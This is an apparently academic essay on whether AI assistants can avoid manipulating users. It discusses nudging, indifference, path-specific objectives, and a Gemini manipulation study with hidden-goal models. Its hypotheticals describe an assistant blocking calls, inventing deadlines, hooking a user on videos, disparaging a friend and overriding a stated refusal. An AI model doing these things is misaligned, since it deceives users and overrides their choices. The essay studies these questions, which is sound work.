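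A study of road safety is better evidence for the third step. Researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of death by 4 in 100,000. The group that first saw a figure of £25 would pay at most £149, while the group that first saw £75 would pay at least £232. It is hard to say what these people would have paid "on their own". Preferences usually have some limits, though. As Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge, most people wouldn't want to save 99% of their income, whatever the form said.

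### Who knows what is good for them?

If people have no settled preferences, the fourth step is also hard to defend. Advocates of *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing options, usually say that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard relies on "purified" preferences, the ones people would have without errors of reasoning, even though behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking to purify. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* likewise rejects the idea that people's choices vary with context because of reasoning errors.

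Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from a debate between Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden. Mary starts in a cheap, basic health plan because it is the default, and she prefers it to the more expensive ones. If she would have come to prefer a more expensive plan just as firmly had she started there, her employer can't use her own judgement to decide which default to set.

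So the third and fourth steps work against each other. The less settled Mary's preferences are, the harder it is both to find a neutral default and to say which default is best by her own standards. A designer could judge defaults by her health or bank balance instead, but would then be choosing her ends for her, which is strong paternalism.

In *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, Sugden (2008) denies that incoherent preferences make paternalism inevitable. On his view, markets work by mutual advantage, which doesn't require coherent preferences. By analogy, Mara's assistant could offer her things she is free to take or refuse, without deciding which of her inconsistent choices reflects her true preferences.

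Sunstein (2024) replies that in hard cases we may have to study people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people select when they choose actively. The second suggestion brings back a baseline based on other people's choices. Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in several countries, including the US, Germany and Australia, endorse nudges towards healthy lifestyles. The surveys are decent evidence that such nudges are popular, but a majority can't consent on Mara's behalf.

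### Tossing a coin or asking

A designer who doesn't want to steer people could leave the choice to chance or to the people themselves. Mara's screen, which has room for only one item at the top, illustrates how either approach would affect the ban. Her grant score was 60 with her draft on top and 45 with the notice of a missed call. Suppose her friendship score is 65 with the draft and 80 with the notice, and that she loses 2 points to the interruption if she is asked which she wants.

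| What the assistant does | Finishing the grant | Being there for the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the draft on top | 60 | 65 |
| Puts the notice on top | 45 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| Asks her | 58 | 78 |

The coin provides a baseline where there seemed to be none. With floors of 52.5 and 72.5, each fixed layout breaks the rule because it leaves one goal below its floor. The assistant may toss the coin or ask Mara, and asking is better for both goals. So the assistant doesn't have to decide what is best for her just because no action is neutral.

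A lottery, like the random video feed, is only as neutral as the list it draws from. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, also point out that a landscape architect can hardly randomise a park, and that a truly random choice could produce a harmful arrangement. For example, a cafeteria might put iron-enriched food in the most prominent place, which would benefit most customers but could badly harm those with a rare condition that makes iron build up in the body. They ask why a manager who removes such layouts before drawing lots should not also remove the ones that do nobody any good.

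The manager removed the first group of layouts because they damage people's organs. Merely useless layouts don't, so the manager can keep them without being inconsistent. A manager who instead keeps answering "why not?" to further removals will end up with only the best layout.

Sunstein and Thaler object to asking people because many would rather not choose, which makes requiring a choice paternalistic too. Requiring a choice also influences the outcome. When employees had to decide about the savings plan, more enrolled than under an opt-in system, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch view required choice more favourably in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They think it can counteract people's lapses without pushing them towards either option.

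People's attention is also limited. Ivanković and Moles describe Jeff, a pupil who reads his cafeteria's posters about hidden influences for a few days, then gets busy with exams and stops noticing them. If an assistant asked Mara about every item on her screen, she would soon stop paying attention to the questions. It would do better to ask about the choices that matter and let her delegate the rest. If she lets it decide how to arrange her screen, it will still influence her, but with her permission.

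### Foreseeing an effect and intending it

Hausman and Welch accept that unavoidable influence must be permissible. They still see an important difference between calculated influence and influence that just happens, because calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". On their view, the butler may serve eggs, but serving them *so that* Petrov retires would impose the butler's will on him.

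Ivanković and Moles think this difference shrinks when the designer can predict people well. Carolyn manages a cafeteria and knows roughly how every possible layout affects what customers eat. When a customer complains of manipulation, she replies that she had to pick some layout and knew what each would do. Bill has studied the subject for a week and knows the effect of only one layout. He can't give the same reply, because he could have chosen not to try that layout.

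Carolyn loses her job over the complaint, and staff who know nothing about behaviour happen to produce almost the same layout. Her successor, James, understands exactly what the layout does and leaves it in place. If the customer has no complaint against James, it is hard to see what the complaint against Carolyn was. Ivanković and Moles conclude that when someone can predict the effects of every option, it makes little moral difference whether they change things or leave them alone.

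They make a similar claim about intending an effect and merely foreseeing it, but more tentatively, and they put the burden of proof on those who disagree. In support, they cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harm to be intentional but usually didn't judge foreseen benefits that way. These findings fit a floor better than a maximum, because they suggest that people hold a good predictor responsible for the harm it lets through but don't give it the same credit for benefits.

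Ivanković and Moles also drop the fourth step of the cafeteria argument. Their version removes the objection that someone has arranged people's choices, but it does not establish which choices to encourage, so the manager still needs separate reasons for favouring salad.

### Sunstein on what is wrong with manipulation

In Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation*, the chapter *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* argues that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, since even the weather nudges people. Another chapter, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right against manipulation. The two positions are compatible because manipulation is only one kind of influence. According to the book's *Epilogue*, some of the worst cases of manipulation involve trickery, in which hidden influences make it harder for people to reflect and deliberate. The cafeteria director can choose an order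 for the food, as she must, without hiding her reasons.

Sunstein doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. It might be good, for example, for a doctor to manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. The book has a similar story about lying. When Sunstein's father had a brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious. Sunstein doesn't know whether she was wrong to do it.

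*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, which Sunstein had already set out in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022). The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders.

The welfarist reason is in slight tension with the cafeteria argument. In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler called it "obviously false" that almost everyone nearly always chooses better for themselves than a third party would. Both claims can be true if people *usually* know best, and an easy way to opt out protects those who do. But the welfarist reason gets weaker as the influencer learns more. If Mara's assistant has read her messages for two years and predicts her moods better than she does, it is no longer an ignorant outsider.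 Each improvement in the software would weaken a purely welfarist objection to manipulation, while the Kantian objection would remain as strong as before.

### How far does good prediction take the argument?

Predicting what people will do is different from knowing what is good for them. The butler knows that eggs lead to retirement, but it can't infer from this whether Petrov should retire. Better prediction therefore strengthens the second step of the cafeteria argument much more than the fourth.

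Ivanković and Moles have in mind designers who predict how groups will behave, such as casino planners who know that most gamblers will leave poorer but not who will pull which lever. An AI that knows one person well could predict that person's next decision. It could hardly excuse itself by saying it had merely left things alone, and Mara could reasonably hold it responsible for harm it foresaw from an arrangement it chose.

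How far this applies depends on what the AI controls. Carolyn is responsible for her cafeteria but not for her customers' kitchens. An assistant that runs Mara's screen, phone and calendar controls much more. If it foresees her friend's call and could block it, letting the phone ring starts to look like another arrangement it has chosen. A developer who wants to keep the floor at 40 then needs a better defence than "the assistant did nothing". One such defence is that the phone is Mara's, she can decide whether to answer it, and she never asked the assistant to decide for her. This defence relies on her authority over her own life, so better prediction doesn't weaken it.

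The argument is most convincing when the AI has to choose, can't sensibly ask, and knows that one option is clearly better for the person, as with the parking default. It should then choose that option, since doing so overrides nobody. But an assistant makes many such choices every week, and if it makes them all by its own idea of what is good for Mara, they could change her life considerably without her noticing.

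One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the butler tell Petrov how breakfast will affect him, so that he can resist the influence if he doesn't endorse it. The commenter admitted that this works less well when the AI is much more intelligent than the person. Armstrong's own remedy is for the butler to ignore what it knows about breakfast's effect on Petrov when it chooses what to serve.

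## Can manipulation be banned without comparing outcomes?

Armstrong calls this remedy *indifference*. An indifferent AI may know how its actions would affect a person's decision, but it doesn't use that knowledge to choose between them. The butler can know that eggs lead to retirement and still pick breakfast by price and nutrition. Nobody has to work out whether Petrov is better off retired, so the rule seems to need no floor b that a developer could set too high.

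In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Armstrong notes that indifference needs an exact definition, but doesn't give one.

### Cutting the path through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a mathematical version. It starts from a diagram with four boxes: the AI's action, the person's state of mind, the rest of the world, and the AI's reward. Arrows run from the action to both the state of mind and the rest of the world, and from each of those to the reward. The AI has an incentive to control the person's state of mind if a chain of arrows runs from the action, through that state, to the reward.

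To remove the incentive, they delete every arrow by which the action could reach the person's state of mind, directly or through the rest of the world. They delete the arrows only from the calculation that trains the AI, since the AI can still influence people in reality. The calculation then needs some other value for the state of mind, so it uses the one the person would have had if the AI had taken a default action. The AI maximises

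**U(a, Z(ā))**

where a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action, Z(ā) is the person's state after the default action, and U is the total reward.

In their small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. The path-specific calculation assumes that the person stays there whatever the agent does, so barging and then taking the short way scores 0. An agent using this calculation therefore takes the long way and scores 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

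A penalty for barging would have worked just as well here. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for states they call *delicate*, which are easy to influence for the worse and hard to write a reward for. Someone's political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to list the correct ones.

Now suppose that training rewards Mara's assistant for how well her evening goes, judged by the goals she holds at the end of it. As before, she starts by putting the grant first, and she will change her mind if her friend's call gets through. The developer treats her goals as delicate. To keep the numbers simple, assume that criticising the friend and showing videos affect the evening only by changing what she wants.

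| The assistant's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score, goals as at the start (grant) | Path-specific score, goals as with an idle assistant (friend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Answers questions | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Blocks the call and writes the application | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Runs down the friend | 55 | 40 | 80 |
| Gets her hooked on videos | 100 | 40 | 80 |

An ordinary maximiser gets Mara hooked on videos. With either path-specific score, the videos are worth no more than doing nothing, because everything the assistant would gain from them depends on changing her goals. The same is true of criticising her friend to her. This improves on scoring the evening by the goals Mara started with, which would have rewarded the assistant for turning her against her friend.

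### The baseline comes back

The two path-specific columns differ because they use different defaults for Mara's goals. If the calculation uses the goals she had at the start, the assistant blocks her call and writes the application. If it uses the goals she would have had with an idle assistant, the assistant lets the call through. So the method still needs a baseline, but for what Mara wants rather than how well she must do.

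Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill it in. The most principled is to simulate what would happen to the person under a default policy that people trust. If that is too hard, a developer can use a rule for how such states usually change, or assume that the state stays as it is. These resemble the inaction and status quo baselines, except that the agent starts from the person's present state at each decision. If the assistant does change Mara's goals, its next calculation starts from the new ones.

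A default for her goals can't be set too high the way a floor can. But an indifferent AI is still a maximiser with one motive removed, so it will do whatever scores best by every other route, which in the middle column means taking over.

An assistant with no motive to change someone may also have no reason not to. In the last column, disparaging the friend scores the same as doing nothing, so the assistant might do either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require *stability*, meaning that influence the AI didn't aim for is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spot but not when handled at random.

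Their own experiment simulated a case without stability, in which systems recommend articles to users who grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. A system that simply predicts well will show people more of what they like, which strengthens the liking. If the articles that most interest someone are also the ones that would radicalise them, an indifferent system may radicalise them by accident.

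Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable. Developers also can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment beyond a single step, so they have to simulate the person or make further assumptions. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical decision.

### Four features of manipulation

Indifference deals with the AI's incentives, which are only one part of what people mean by manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review earlier definitions and find four recurring features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

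An AI has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Developers can look for incentives in a diagram like the one above without knowing how the person would otherwise have fared. They need a default only when they try to remove the incentive.

*Intent* requires more than an incentive, because an AI may never act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect its objective. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a more precise test from earlier work. An AI intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other policy just as good by the AI's own objective. Suppose the assistant shows Mara videos, but she was certain to get hooked whatever it did. If showing her the weather forecast would then have served its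 objective just as well, it was showing the videos to get her hooked. This test compares the AI's options by the AI's own objective, so it needs no baseline for Mara's welfare, but it does need access to that objective, which is hard to extract from a language model.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common view that manipulation means influencing someone, in pursuit of a goal, without their full awareness or understanding. This definition needs no baseline either, but it requires deciding what people must be aware of. Mara might know that she is talking to an AI but have no idea how its developer trained it, and hardly anyone could explain why the AI produced a particular sentence.

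Only *harm* needs a baseline for how the person is doing. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers can choose one without making value judgements. If people would have become more polarised without a recommender system, it is not obvious that their "natural" views are the right comparison. It is also unclear what "without" means, as it was when Mara could have used a rival assistant.

A ban on all intentional influence, harmful or not, would avoid the problem but would also forbid useful systems. For example, a system that chooses maths exercises has to change what students believe about maths to be of any use. Students can also ask for that influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated.

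A ban on lying alone would be too narrow. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do it by talking about real, recent crashes.

### Counting manipulative techniques

The Google DeepMind experiments on Gemini 3 Pro are a practical example of a test of process. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. By this definition, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's reasoning, but it does *outcome harm* only if it works and the resulting change is bad for the person.

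The study had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, then either read cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Afterwards they rated it again and had a chance to act on their new rating, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

About a third of them read the cards. Another third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques to pursue its hidden goal. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and that was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

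To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Calculating these figures doesn't require a baseline, because the checking model only judges whether each response contains a technique such as a false promise.

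The results for outcomes were much less consistent. On policy, both models changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, instructing the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards, but made no significant difference to how many people changed sides or staked money. On supplements, the model without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs.

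That last result may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The supplement cards, which looked like reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a higher baseline.

People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it where the model disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

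Counting manipulative techniques would catch the lie that motivates Mara, which every floor so far has allowed, even if the count is a poor guide to outcomes. The lie is an invented deadline, which counts as false urgency whether or not it helps her.

The count also misses hidden goals. The model without instructions to manipulate still had one, but the checker found none of the eight techniques in 91.2% of its responses. According to the paper, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so those responses don't clearly qualify.

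### A law that uses both kinds of test

*Article 5* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act combines process and outcome. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, four conditions have to hold together:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
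3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition contains a baseline, presumably what the person would have decided if the system had not used the technique. This is much easier to handle than a floor on attainable utility, because it only matters whether the decision would have been different, and nobody has to estimate how well the person could have done at a hundred possible goals. An AI can always comply by avoiding the techniques, so the ban never obliges it to steer anyone.

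The fourth condition makes the law narrow. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions sufficiently important effects on people's health or financial interests. The deadline that motivates Mara is deceptive and probably changes what she does that evening, but it does her no significant harm, so the law allows it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, which is partly why they study effects well below the legal threshold.

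Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend interpreting the prohibitions narrowly. Authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, but none had announced any action when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the prohibitions in early 2026.

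### Can an indifferent AI teach?

Tests of process have a drawback when the AI has something difficult to explain. Suppose the developer treats Mara's beliefs as delicate, as well as her goals. Answering her questions helps her only by changing what she knows. The path-specific calculation assumes that she knows no more than she would with an idle assistant, so with her original goals, answering now scores 40 instead of 55, the same as doing nothing. Writing the application for her still scores 90, because the assistant can do that without her learning anything. The rule is meant to protect her judgement, but it would reward the assistant for doing the work without informing her.

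Steven Byrnes raises a more general version of this worry in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes likes the idea of an AI that provides relevant information and has no stake in what people end up wanting, and thinks it fits our intuitions about manipulation well. But Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover true and surprising things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people.

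An AI can't explain things well unless it cares whether people understand. Byrnes wants something like a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI deliberately optimises what people believe, and their beliefs affect what they want. If the assistant patiently gets Mara to see that her project can't work, she will probably stop wanting the grant.

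This seems right about teaching, but it does not follow that the AI must care about everything a student concludes. Several commenters on the post tried to separate teaching from caring about every conclusion. One suggested that an AI should aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not for them to accept the conclusion. If someone understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not press further. This is probably the best of the answers, and good teachers already do something like it. But it is hard to tell prejudice from confusion, and an AI that thinks its argument is conclusive may take any disagreement as a sign that the student hasn't understood yet, and keep explaining.

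Another commenter would let the AI influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, mostly by answering questions people have asked, without considering what they will do with the answers. The AI could sometimes volunteer an argument, if it did so openly and without pushing hard. The commenter admitted that this would make the AI's help worse. The restriction would also rule out some welcome foresight, such as explaining the grant rules first because Mara is about to break one.

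A third proposal, much like Turner's blue shoes test, is to check whether the result depends on the person. It has the same weakness, since everyone who learns arithmetic properly also gets the same answers. It works better for choices that should depend on taste.

None of these answers helps if the AI is wrong. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also notices where people are "confused" and tries hard to correct them, and may not be able to tell that they aren't the nerd. The commenter thought it matters whether the listener wants to hear the argument. That seems a useful addition, because Mara can tell the assistant to drop the subject without first proving it wrong.

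### Harm without manipulation

Suppose the assistant tells Mara it will delete her draft, and then deletes it. It has told her the truth, hidden nothing and left her reasoning intact. A ban on manipulative techniques permits this, although she now has almost no chance of getting the grant. The ban also permits the assistant to block her friend's call, as long as it tells her. Carroll and colleagues would class some acts of this kind as coercion, which narrows a person's options without impairing their ability to decide. Their example is a search engine that hides results from users who depend on it.

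A floor rule forbids both acts, because each pushes one of Mara's scores below its floor of 40 or 80. It permits the motivating lie, which a rule about techniques forbids. A developer who wanted to prevent all three would need both rules. An idle assistant would satisfy both, provided the floors are set at what Mara could do with an idle assistant.

That combination still allows one kind of paternalism. Suppose Mara has said she wants to write the application herself. While she is on the phone to her friend, the assistant tells her it is going to finish the application, and does so. Her scores are now 90 and 80, and the assistant has been completely honest. To forbid this, the developer would need a third rule requiring the assistant to accept a refusal.
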